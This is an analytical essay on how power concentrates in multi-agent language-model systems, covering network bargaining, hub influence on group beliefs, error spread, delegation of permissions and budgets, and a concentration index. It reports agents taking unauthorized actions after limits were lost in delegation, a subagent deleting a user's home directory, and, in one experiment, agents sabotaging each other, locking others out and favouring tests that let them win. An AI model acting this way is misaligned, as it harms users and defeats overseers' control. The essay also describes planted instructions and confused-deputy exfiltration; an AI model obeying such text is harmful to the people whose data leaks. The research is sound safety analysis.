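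A hub gets a large share only if it demands one. If it habitually makes generous offers, its partners may do much better than the theory predicts. But Qian and colleagues never mixed the three types of player, so the experiment doesn't show how generous language models would fare against a program that asks for a lot.

### A market where some agents miss out

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an exclusion experiment. It simulates a freight market in which every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, and an algorithm then matches each party with at most one partner. Nine programs, ranging from fixed rules to reinforcement learning, played on both sides. The balanced market had nine shippers and nine carriers. In each of the other two markets, one side had only seven.

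Scarcity changed earnings in the direction the theory predicts. Across the nine programs, carriers made an average of $48 per negotiation in the balanced market, $71 when carriers were scarce and $30 when shippers were scarce. For completed deals alone, the averages were about $59, $80 and $45. The changes were much smaller than the all-or-nothing division in a balanced outcome, but the rules kept carriers' offers close to a reference price, so carriers couldn't ask for everything.

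Part of the effect probably came from the matching algorithm rather than from bargaining. The programs had no information about their rivals, but when shippers were scarce, the algorithm matched the shippers with the cheapest carriers. One program had learned to negotiate only in isolated pairs, where agreeing on a price was enough. As a carrier, it found a match in 62 percent of negotiations in the balanced market, but only 16 percent when shippers were scarce. When it did find a match, it still got good prices, about $255 above the reference price per deal.

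This shows that exclusion can harm software that ignores it. It doesn't show how language models respond to exclusion, because de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested them only in a small balanced market with four parties on each side. The nine models, none larger than 72 billion parameters, lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The largest DeepSeek model completed only 2.5 percent of possible deals because it was too slow for the 90-second limit on the computer used. Speed also decided who got a deal in *Magentic Marketplace*.

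### What experiments on networks of models have tested

Other studies have put language models into networks to study different questions. *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes nine simulations of 64 agents over 150 rounds, run with the model DeepSeek-R1. After each interaction, the model determined how much the relationship between the agents had improved or worsened. Chen and colleagues report that agents were less likely to reciprocate a relationship when one depended much more on the other, which they describe as consistent with Emerson's power-dependence theory.

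This study is weak evidence for the kind of power at issue here. The agents had no gain to divide, so it measures whether relationships were mutual, not who got better terms. The result also follows partly from the definitions. Chen and colleagues measure an agent's dependence on another as the share of its total relationship strength that goes to that agent. If B has no relationship with A, B's dependence on A is zero, so a one-sided relationship looks unbalanced by definition.

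Earlier work used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player decides whether to pay a cost to benefit its neighbours. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated, with language models, an experiment in which people cooperated when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded their number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the network. GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than in a fixed network, the opposite of what people do.

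These models are now mainly of historical interest. A larger follow-up, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), found large differences in cooperation between models in a regular grid of 625 agents. It then tested one model in both the grid and an uneven network of 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Cooperation was similar in the two networks, as it had been when people played, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores network structure. In addition, players in a prisoner's dilemma interact with all their neighbours at once, so nobody is excluded.

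In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) had three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet trade resources that were worth more in combination. When one agent delivered much less than it had promised, later trade with it fell by 97 percent. But all three agents could trade with each other throughout, so none had a better network position than the others.

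### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the classic exchange experiments with language models. Cost is probably not the reason, since Liang and Xu ran almost ten thousand negotiations.

A direct repetition of the experiments with people would allow the standard one deal per agent in each round. It would also keep the network fixed for many rounds, which Bayati and colleagues describe as typical of those experiments. Lines of three, four and five agents would cover both strong and weak power, and a hub with three partners and one lateral link would test whether an extra link changes the terms. A hub with three partners and three slots could serve as a control, since no agent faces exclusion. Researchers could then compare the agents' shares with the balanced and credible predictions, and with what people got in the same networks.

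For software, the design would have to change so that each model plays in every position, both in groups of the same model and in mixed groups. Otherwise, differences between companies' models could look like effects of the network. The average gap between Qwen and OpenAI buyers in Liang and Xu's study was 30 percentage points, while the balanced outcome puts an inner agent in a line of four only 17 points above an even split.

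The experiment should also collect all offers before any agent can accept one, so that the fastest model doesn't win just because it is fast. Models may have seen the original papers in training, so the instructions should avoid the papers' wording and labels. Because prompts affect bargaining so much, it would help to run the test with and without an instruction to earn as many points as possible.

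The line of three would be the most informative network to test first, because exclusion had its largest effect on people there. If language models split the points evenly in that network, exclusion would give an orchestrator little advantage in a market of such agents. If the middle agent took nearly everything whichever model played it, that would be good reason to expect the other results to carry over. If its share depended heavily on the model, finding concentrations of power would require knowing which model occupies each position as well as how the agents are connected.

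## What a hub does to the group's answers

A hub can influence what a group concludes even when the agents have nothing to bargain over. It exchanges messages with every other agent, and in an orchestrator system it usually writes the final answer. Researchers have tested this influence on language models far more thoroughly than bargaining power. Several studies found that a mistake at the hub spreads much further than one at the edge of the network, yet a large comparison of agent designs credits the orchestrator with catching other agents' mistakes.

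### How opinions move through a star

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply to AI agents a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group change their minds. Each agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. After each round of messages, it updates that belief:

new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × α × current belief + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × neighbours' average belief

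Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, or how strongly it holds on to its initial view. Its resistance to peers, α, is how much of its current view it keeps from one round to the next. The neighbours' average uses weights that add up to 1. An agent is persuasive if its neighbours give it a large weight.

Take a star with a hub and five outer agents, and let γ be 0.2 and α be 0.5 for all of them. The hub gives each outer agent a weight of 1/5. An outer agent has no neighbour except the hub, so the hub gets its full weight. Once beliefs have stopped changing, the rule simplifies to

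belief = 1/3 × initial belief + 2/3 × neighbours' average belief

Suppose the hub starts out certain of some answer, and the outer agents start out certain that it is wrong. Let h be the probability that the hub finally assigns to this answer, and o the probability that each outer agent finally assigns to it. Then h = 1/3 + 2/3 × o and o = 2/3 × h, so h = 0.6 and o = 0.4. If a single outer agent, rather than the hub, had started out certain of the answer, h would have been only 0.08. The hub's initial belief therefore counts 7.5 times as much in its final belief as any outer agent's does. These weights don't depend on who is right, so a lone outer agent has just as little influence when its answer is correct.

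A completely stubborn agent (γ = 1) never gives up a wrong answer. If the hub is the stubborn agent, each outer agent's belief in the wrong answer rises from 0 to 0.4 after one round, 0.56 after two and 0.62 after three, and levels off at 0.67. If an outer agent is the stubborn one, the hub's belief levels off at 0.21 and the other outer agents' at 0.14. In a full mesh of six agents with one stubborn agent, the others' belief levels off at 0.29.

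Adding outer agents weakens the influence of a faulty outer agent but not that of a faulty hub. With 20 outer agents instead of five, one faulty outer agent pulls the hub to only 0.06, while a faulty hub still pulls every outer agent to 0.67. In the star of six, a faulty outer agent accounts for more than half of the group's average belief only if the hub gives it over 71 percent of its attention, as an orchestrator might if it relies on one specialist for nearly everything.

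An outer position limits the damage only because the other agents keep some attachment to their initial views. If γ is zero for everyone else, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings the whole group to that opinion, and its position affects only how long this takes. If γ is zero and no agent is faulty, everyone ends up agreeing. With equal α, the hub's initial opinion then counts for half of the result, however many outer agents there are.

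### Testing the opinion model

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Groups of six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. Half of the 200 questions required common sense, and the rest required picking the right software tool for a request. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The researchers counted how many of the other agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the group got right when nobody interfered.

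| Position of the faulty agent | Worked example: other agents' average belief in the wrong answer | Experiment: correct agents who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 67% | 65% |
| Full mesh | 29% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 15% | 24% |

A faulty agent did about twice as much damage at the hub as in the mesh, and 2.7 times as much as at the edge. The close match between the two columns is partly luck, because they measure different things and I chose the values in the worked example for easy arithmetic.

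Abedini and colleagues proved that in any group of three or more agents where one never changes its answer, that agent has the most influence when it is the hub and the least when it is at the edge of a star.

Abedini and colleagues fitted the formula afterwards to the beliefs the agents reported in each round; the agents did not use it themselves. The fit was good, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). When fitted only to the beliefs up to round seven, the formula predicted the last three rounds with an R² between 0.77 and 0.97. Vulnerability varied widely between models. In one set of tests, the share of agents who switched, averaged over the three positions, ranged from 9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 49 percent for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model.

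Every agent in these groups worked on the same question, and the experiment counted how many changed their minds. By contrast, when an orchestrator writes the final answer, only its belief matters to the user. A completely stubborn orchestrator then decides the answer by itself, while a stubborn subagent in the worked example moves the answer by only 0.21.

### How a single error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim more like an infection. Each agent has some probability of having adopted the claim. In each round, an agent that has adopted it passes it on to each reader with probability β, and an agent drops it with probability δ. While few agents have adopted the claim, this is approximately

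s(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s(t) + β × A × s(t)

where s(t) lists the agents' probabilities in round t, and A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages. The claim starts to spread if β × ρ > δ. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the factor by which one round of passing things along the links multiplies the pattern that comes to dominate. The leading eigenvector describes that pattern, with one entry for each agent.

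For a star with n outer agents, you can work out both by hand. Give the hub the entry h and each outer agent the entry o. One round of messages gives the hub n × o, because it reads all the outer agents, and gives each outer agent h, because it reads only the hub. The pattern keeps its shape if both entries grow by the same factor:

n × o = ρ × h

h = ρ × o

This gives ρ = √n and h = √n × o. The hub has the largest entry because it collects from every outer agent, while each outer agent collects only from the hub. With four outer agents, the hub's entry is twice theirs, so an error that starts at the hub contributes twice as much to the dominant pattern as an equal error that starts at an outer agent.

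Errors don't necessarily spread faster in a star than in other topologies. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from groups of five agents that passed on a meaningless codeword. In the star, β was 0.67 and ρ is 2, so βρ was 1.34. In the mesh, β was 0.37 and ρ is 4, so βρ was 1.48. Both products are far above δ, which was 0 in the star and 0.025 in the mesh. Where the error starts matters a great deal in a star but not in a mesh, because all positions in a mesh are equal.

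The threshold is misleading for chains. In a one-way chain no message comes back, so ρ is 0 and the rule predicts that an error will not spread. Yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents in the chain. Xie and colleagues call the risk score they derive from the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

They also planted a realistic error, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in two popular frameworks for building agent teams. Both frameworks arrange the agents in a star.

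| Framework | Infection rate, error starts at the hub | Infection rate, error starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.29 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.31 |

These ratios are much larger than the eigenvector suggests. With three workers, as in the other tests of these frameworks, the hub's entry is only 1.7 times a worker's. One likely reason is that the linear model gives every link the same β. In an orchestrator system, though, the hub sends instructions, while workers send reports that the hub can question or leave out.

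Factors other than topology also affect how far an error spreads. When the error started with the first agent in the workflow, it reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, which included chains and meshes, and 89 percent of agents in the sixth. Some of the teams had a reviewer, but it didn't reliably stop the error. In a separate test with false claims worded to look credible, 98 to 100 percent of LangGraph's final results contained the claim, compared with 32 to 52 percent of CrewAI's, although both use a star topology.

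### Hubs without authority

In most of these systems the hub also has a special role, such as manager or supervisor. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies hubs that are just well-connected peers. It uses the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each picks one of two words. A pair succeeds if both pick the same word. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. After many meetings, the whole population usually settles on one word.

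Running 10,000 live agents would have cost too much, so the simulation used lookup tables of how four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, respond to each possible memory. Passaro and colleagues started with a population that had settled on one of two words and added dissenters who always used the other. They looked for the smallest share of dissenters that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The table below gives the median of these shares.

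| Position of the dissenters | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

In the uneven network, about half the agents had four or five links and a few had as many as 100. About 260 well-placed dissenters could overturn a convention that took 1,600 randomly placed ones to overturn. The gap between the averages was smaller, 9 percent against 21 percent, because some conventions were hard to overturn from any position. In every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested, it took fewer well-placed dissenters than randomly placed ones.

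The advantage of these hubs comes largely from how often they meet others. Agents in the best-connected group had on average 12.6 times as many links and meetings as those in the least-connected group. Even so, the largest hub had links to only 1 percent of the population, and no hub wrote a final answer for the group. An orchestrator is linked to a much larger share of its group and also writes the final answer, although a task with a correct answer gives the other agents more reason to resist its influence than an arbitrary choice between two words does.

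*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent passes on a biased judgement. Agents running on Qwen and Gemma models made yes-or-no predictions about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, will reoffend, or will return to hospital. Chataigner and colleagues ran each group twice, once normally and once with a prepared biased answer replacing one or more agents' own answers, and counted how many later decisions differed. This count measures how far a biased message spreads. In Abedini and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the faulty agent argued for its answer throughout.

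In a star network, a biased answer from the central agent changed more decisions than one from an agent at the edge. Chains and cycles were generally affected most, more than the star, while a fully connected network and a sparser mesh were affected less. Some models adopted the bias, others became less consistent without adopting it, and others moved away from it. Combining the agents' answers often cancelled out individual changes, so an audit of only the final decisions can miss them.

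### How much depends on the hub's own ability

A hub can limit the group even when it isn't faulty. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had star networks of seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. The hub read the other six agents' judgements and formed its own. A formula then combined all seven, multiplying each judgement by the agent's stated confidence. It gave the hub a weight of α and every other agent 1 − α, so this α measures how much the hub relies on its own judgement.

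If all agents are equally confident, an α of 0.5 gives the hub one vote, like every other agent. An α of 0.75 gives it three votes, so the hub and any two others can outvote the remaining four. With GPT-4o, the group's accuracy was 69 percent when the hub had no vote, 77 percent when it had one, and 82 percent when it had three and the others could still overrule it. When the hub decided alone after reading the reports, accuracy fell back to 77 percent. Han and colleagues write that accuracy rises steadily with the hub's weight, but their results show this drop for all three models they tested.

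In similar mixtures of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents, a GPT-4o hub was right 82 percent of the time and a GPT-3.5 hub was right 77 percent of the time. The GPT-3.5 hub's verdict matched 81 percent of the judgements from other GPT-3.5 agents but only 69 percent of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate.

Han and colleagues suggest that a hub prefers reasoning that resembles its own. A simpler possible explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would agree more often even without such a preference. Either way, a weak orchestrator may not make good use of stronger subagents. The models are old and the gap was only five percentage points, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

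### What an orchestrator catches

The main evidence for a central orchestrator comes from Kim and colleagues, whose results on financial analysis and planning appeared at the start. The current version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table compares the average scores of two of the designs with the single agent's.

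| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The comparison is useful because both designs are stars, but only the orchestrator can compare and correct the agents' work. The orchestrator did better on five of the six benchmarks, so a hub generally does better when it uses judgement. The orchestrator design also used 285 percent more tokens than a single agent, while the independent agents used 58 percent more.

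The case for an orchestrator over other designs is weaker. The orchestrator clearly beat the single agent only on financial analysis, and there independent agents got most of the gain without anyone checking their work. Agents that debated as equals in a mesh scored 0.609 on that benchmark, close to the orchestrator's 0.631. The mesh was slightly behind the orchestrator on software repair but ahead on web research, office tasks and planning. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination for software repair and command-line work, so differences of a few percent there may be noise.

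Their best-known figures compare how much each design amplifies errors, with a single agent counting as 1. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for the mesh, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the orchestrator. The current version specifies that these are "trace-level" figures. They estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures between agents caused, not how many more answers were wrong.

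The effect on final results was far smaller. Averaged over all benchmarks, independent agents failed 63 percent of tasks and single agents failed 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues put this task-level ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for multi-agent designs. In their statistical model of all 260 combinations, error amplification had no significant effect on performance once they accounted for efficiency and other measures of coordination. These figures are consistent with an orchestrator stopping errors from causing more work, but they don't show that it prevents most wrong answers.

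### Why the same hub can stop errors and spread them

An orchestrator can catch its subagents' errors before they reach the user, but nobody checks the orchestrator's own work. Suppose that each of five subagents has a 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake. If nobody checks their work, the chance of at least one mistake in the final answer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If an orchestrator catches three quarters of these mistakes but has a 5 percent chance of making one itself, the chance falls to 1 − 0.975⁵ × 0.95, or 16 percent. With these numbers, the orchestrator helps as long as its own chance of a mistake is below 33 percent.

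The attack experiments instead test what happens once the hub has already gone wrong. Their results for outer agents are evidence that hubs filter errors. In LangGraph, an error that started with a worker had an infection rate of just 9.7 percent, because it could reach the other workers only through the supervisor. In Abedini and colleagues' experiment, a faulty agent at the edge of a star did less damage than one in a mesh, where it could communicate with every other agent directly.

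Their figures also allow a rough comparison of the two topologies. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of the six agents, the average damage in the star is

(65% + 5 × 24%) / 6 = 31%

compared with 33 percent in the mesh. So against accidents that strike at random, the star is about as safe as the mesh. Against an attacker who can choose which agent to corrupt, it is about half as safe. The calculation assumes that every agent is equally likely to fail. Using a stronger model as the orchestrator would improve the odds for the star, while giving the orchestrator more untrusted material to read would worsen them.

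Making the orchestrator harder to persuade doesn't remove the problem. In the worked example, raising the hub's stubbornness from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the influence of each outer agent's initial view on the hub's final belief from 8 to 2 percent, so a mistaken subagent does much less harm. But a subagent that correctly disagrees loses just as much influence, while the influence of the hub's own first impression rises from 60 to 90 percent. This differs from losing facts when an agent merges reports, because the hub has read the objection and still gives it little weight.

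How well an orchestrator filters errors depends on whether it can tell good reports from bad ones. If it runs the same model as its subagents and checks their work only by reading it, it will probably miss many of the mistakes it would have made itself. Running a subagent's code gives the orchestrator evidence that doesn't depend on either agent's beliefs, so it can reject faulty work without dismissing a subagent that is right.

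## Permissions, budgets and the right to delegate

An orchestrator can test a subagent's code only if it has permission to run code. Permissions like this give an agent a kind of power that doesn't depend on its links to other agents or on how persuasive it is. The same is true of a budget, which lets an agent spend money or use computing time up to a limit, and of the right to delegate, which lets it create other agents and give them some of its authority.

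### A delegation, step by step

Suppose the client's firm gives agent A, which orchestrates the financial analysis, a budget of $100 and five rights: to search the paid database of filings, edit the project's files, run code, e-mail the client and create subagents. A creates agent B to search for filings and gives it $10, access to the database and the right to create a helper. B finds more filings than it can read, so it creates a helper with $4 and access to the database.

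An agent that delegates keeps the permissions it passes on, but it no longer has the money it hands over. A and B each keep their access to the database after passing it on, so A, B and B's helper can all search the filings. A has $90 left after paying B, and B has $6 left after paying its helper.

*Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agent systems, enforces this division by subtracting a subagent's allowance from its parent's budget. (An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its budget by delegating.) If every agent's own spending plus the allowances it hands out stay within its budget, the whole tree of agents can't spend more than the orchestrator started with. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction over the tree.

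In practice, budget accounting often fails. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 overruns, including cases where several subagents sharing a budget each check the balance before any of the others has recorded its spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes another failure, in which a controller gives up on a silent worker and refunds its allowance, but the worker then finishes, so the same allowance covers two things.

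Coding tools tend to pass broad permissions on to subagents. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a subagent inherits every tool available to subagents unless its definition narrows the list. The tool for creating further subagents is on the same list, so a developer can remove the right to delegate and leave the other tools in place. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, warns that some settings can't be overridden for individual subagents. For example, if the parent agent runs in a mode that approves every action without asking, all its subagents do too. According to OpenAI, Codex also reapplies the approval choices a user made during the session, even if a subagent's own file sets different defaults.

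Security researchers generally recommend the opposite, that rights should shrink at each step. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a rule for this:

scope of an agent = scope of its parent ∩ scope of its role

A scope is a set of rights, and ∩ keeps only the rights that appear in both sets. If B can search the database and create a helper, and the helper's role would allow searching the database and running code, the helper can only search the database. The surrounding software computes the result, so no agent can be persuaded to grant more rights.

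### Why rights pile up at the top

The narrowing rule has an awkward side effect. If agents can pass on only rights that they have, A must hold every right that any agent below it might need:

rights of A ⊇ rights of B ∪ rights of C ∪ rights of D

If the firm later wants a subagent to book meetings, the orchestrator, A, needs access to the calendar, even if A never books a meeting itself. In a tree, each intermediate agent likewise needs every right used in its branch. A's rights therefore grow with the variety of work below it. A also tends to hold these rights for the whole job, whereas a subagent may need its right for only a few minutes.

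The firm could instead give the database login only to B, but A would then depend on B for the filings. Limited forms of delegation fall between giving the orchestrator every right and making it depend on its specialists. Examples include a cap on how often agents may pass a right on and approval by several parties, both listed as delegation types in *Overlaying Governance* (2026).

Broad permissions can cause harm without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 accident in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the problem to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorized and which the agent didn't need to delete files in a single directory.

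### Borrowed rights

A subagent can also benefit from a right it doesn't have. Suppose B can only search, not send e-mail, and it finds a planted document asking for a copy of the draft report. If B tells A that the client's auditor is waiting for the draft at a certain address, and A believes this, A sends the draft. The permission check passes because A has the right to send e-mail. This is known as the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

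The more rights A has accumulated, the more B can use through A. Subagents' influence on the hub's beliefs is therefore more serious when the hub can act than when it only produces an answer. Claude Code's rule that no agent's message counts as the user's approval gives some protection, since B can't approve its own blocked action by claiming that the user agreed. The rule doesn't help if A is allowed to act without approval.

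The service that receives the request often can't catch the mistake either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a subagent may call a tool with a credential that identifies the program it runs in but not the user. The e-mail service can then confirm that the request came from the firm's agent system, but it can't tell whether the client's firm wanted the draft sent.

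### Limits that get lost on the way down

Xu and colleagues tested whether a user's limits get lost when an orchestrator delegates work, as facts can when it merges reports. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user requests some work but reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent has to draft a referral letter and also has the tool to fax it. The tasks involve no attackers or conflicting goals. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

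| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Peers without a supervisor | 86% | 0.7% |
| Supervisor tree, one level | 94% | 2.7% |
| Supervisor tree, two levels | 98% | 11.7% |
| Supervisor tree, three levels | 99% | 19.8% |

The trees got more work done and overstepped far more often. Eight peers did no worse than two, so the number of agents isn't the reason. More than 70% of the missing limits were lost at the first handoff, when the orchestrator restated the user's request. Deeper trees didn't lose limits more often, but their workers were more likely to carry out the forbidden action. It's hard to be sure that depth is the cause, because the deeper trees also had more handoffs and tool calls.

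A strong orchestrator doesn't solve this. Under a supervisor, teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions in only 1 percent of tasks, even though the limit often didn't reach the workers. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead but used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers, the rate rose to 25 percent, compared with about 9 percent for teams made up entirely of Nano. Sol often dropped the limits when it delegated, and the Nano workers were less likely than Sol workers to hold back without them. Pairing an expensive lead with cheap workers is a common way to save money.

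### Which subagent gets to act

An orchestrator with many rights has to decide which subagents to give them to. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this decision depends on a subagent's label. In each of 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator had four subagents. One had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in the material, and the other three sided with the user. The orchestrator could change files only through a subagent it had authorized.

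The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent: the name of its model, its tier (top-range or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Some tasks showed true labels, some swapped them and some hid them. Eight models took turns as orchestrator, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in up to three agent programs, which gave 27,826 usable runs. These are the results for the program in which all eight models ran:

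| Label | What happened | True label | Swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator obtained the risky advice | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | The risky subagent's response governed execution | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Tier | The risky subagent got permission to act | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Tier | The risky subagent carried out the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

Swapping the family label changed who controlled execution in about one task in fourteen. The labels had a much larger effect on whose advice the orchestrator obtained than on who finally acted, so later steps evidently filtered out some of the risk. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the mix of models behind them also changes in the examples that Mao and colleagues print.

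Even when the labels were true and the four subagents came from different families, the one from the orchestrator's own family got about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an equal split would give it. In a test with one model, MiniMax-M3, proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three programs, though sometimes only slightly. A genuine label identifies the model a subagent runs on, but it doesn't show whether something the subagent has read has misled it.

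Authority was also hard to take back. When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in an average of 72 percent of cases across the 16 combinations of model and program, and in 48 percent for the lowest combination. This situation was uncommon, however. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. If all four subagents had reported and the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, the risk still spread in 13 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent if it corrected course afterwards.

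### The right to revoke

The orchestrators discussed so far had their authority from the start. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, three agents started as equals, and some took control by removing the others' rights.

Three agents, each an instance of the same Claude model with its own machine, had to rewrite a program on a shared fourth machine. Each was told to use a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work.

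Each agent had administrator rights on the shared server, including the right to revoke everyone else's. An agent could end the dispute by locking the others' accounts, which Anthropic counts as settlement by force. The other possible outcomes were a truce that all three agents accepted, passivity (all but one gave up), and no settlement.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 percent) ended in a truce, but in some of these an agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access and negotiated. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

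Some truces also ended with one agent winning. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. In one episode, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

The three agents had the same links, the same model and the same rights, so a diagram of who could write to whom would not have predicted which one ended up in charge. The arrangement was unstable because each agent could revoke the others' rights, so an advantage of a few minutes could become permanent. An orchestrator in a coding tool normally faces no such threat from its subagents, but agents from different teams that share a server or a cloud account might.

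### Who answers for a long chain

When something goes wrong several handoffs away from the user, it may be unclear who should answer for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as handing over a task along with authority (what the other agent may do), responsibility (what it has to get done) and accountability (who answers for the outcome).

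If different firms own the three agents in the chain from the client to A, then B, then B's helper, A has no agreement with the helper and may not even know about it. Under the proposal, B checks the helper's work and signs a statement that it did so. A then checks both B's work and the signed statement. If the helper misreads a filing and the client loses money, no firm can avoid responsibility by blaming a subcontractor, because the client holds A's firm responsible, A's firm holds B's responsible, and B's firm holds the helper's responsible.

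As the chain gets longer, it becomes less realistic to expect the client to audit its far end. The proposal therefore adds "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. It also separates the right to do something from the right to let others do it, since an agent may be competent to search a database without being able to judge who else should have access.

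Tomašev and colleagues also borrow two ideas from research on human organizations. One is the zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. For present AI agents, they think this zone ends roughly where safety training triggers a refusal, so a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents unchallenged. The other is the authority gradient, a difference in status so large that junior people, such as co-pilots, don't speak up about mistakes. A subagent that tends to agree with whoever instructs it may also stay silent about mistakes.

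The proposal has not been tested in experiments. A chain of signed statements shows only that each agent checked the work against the instructions it gave. If A dropped the client's limit at the first handoff, as often happened in Xu and colleagues' tests, every later statement could be true and the result still unauthorized. Liability also requires someone who can pay. It could work between firms, but inside a coding tool one user or company owns the whole chain. An orchestrator that accepts liability for every agent below it also has a good reason to take more control over them, so this kind of firebreak might concentrate authority further.

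### Measuring concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It runs from 1/n, when n firms have equal shares, to 1, when one firm has everything. Applying it to agents requires a list of every right and budget. An agent's share of a budget is the fraction it controls. Its share of a right is 1 divided by the number of agents that hold the right, or 0 if the agent isn't one of them. The agent's overall share is the average of its shares across the list.

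The financial analysis example now has a fourth subagent, E, which e-mails the finished report. The list has six entries: the $100 budget and the rights to use the database, use the files, run code, send e-mail and create subagents. A holds all five rights. It has given B access to the database, C access to the files, D the right to run code and E the right to send e-mail, but only A may create subagents. It has also given each subagent $10 and kept $60.

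A's share = (½ + ½ + ½ + ½ + 1 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.6

Each subagent's share = (½ + 0.1) / 6 = 0.1

H = 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

This is as concentrated as a system of 2.5 equal agents (1 divided by 0.40). The same rights could be distributed in two other ways, with the budget unchanged. In one, the client's firm gives each specialist its right directly and A keeps only the right to create subagents. In the other, every subagent inherits all five rights.

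| Arrangement | A's share | Each subagent's share | Index | Rights A can use alone | Rights B can use alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds everything and passes on one right each | 60% | 10% | 0.40 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Specialists get their rights directly | 27% | 18% | 0.21 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Every subagent inherits everything | 27% | 18% | 0.21 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The index is the same for the last two arrangements, even though no agent can finish the job alone in the first, while any of the five could do the whole job, or cause all of the damage, in the second. The index falls whenever another agent receives a copy of a right, although the first agent can still do everything it could before. It works properly for budgets, because delegation divides them.

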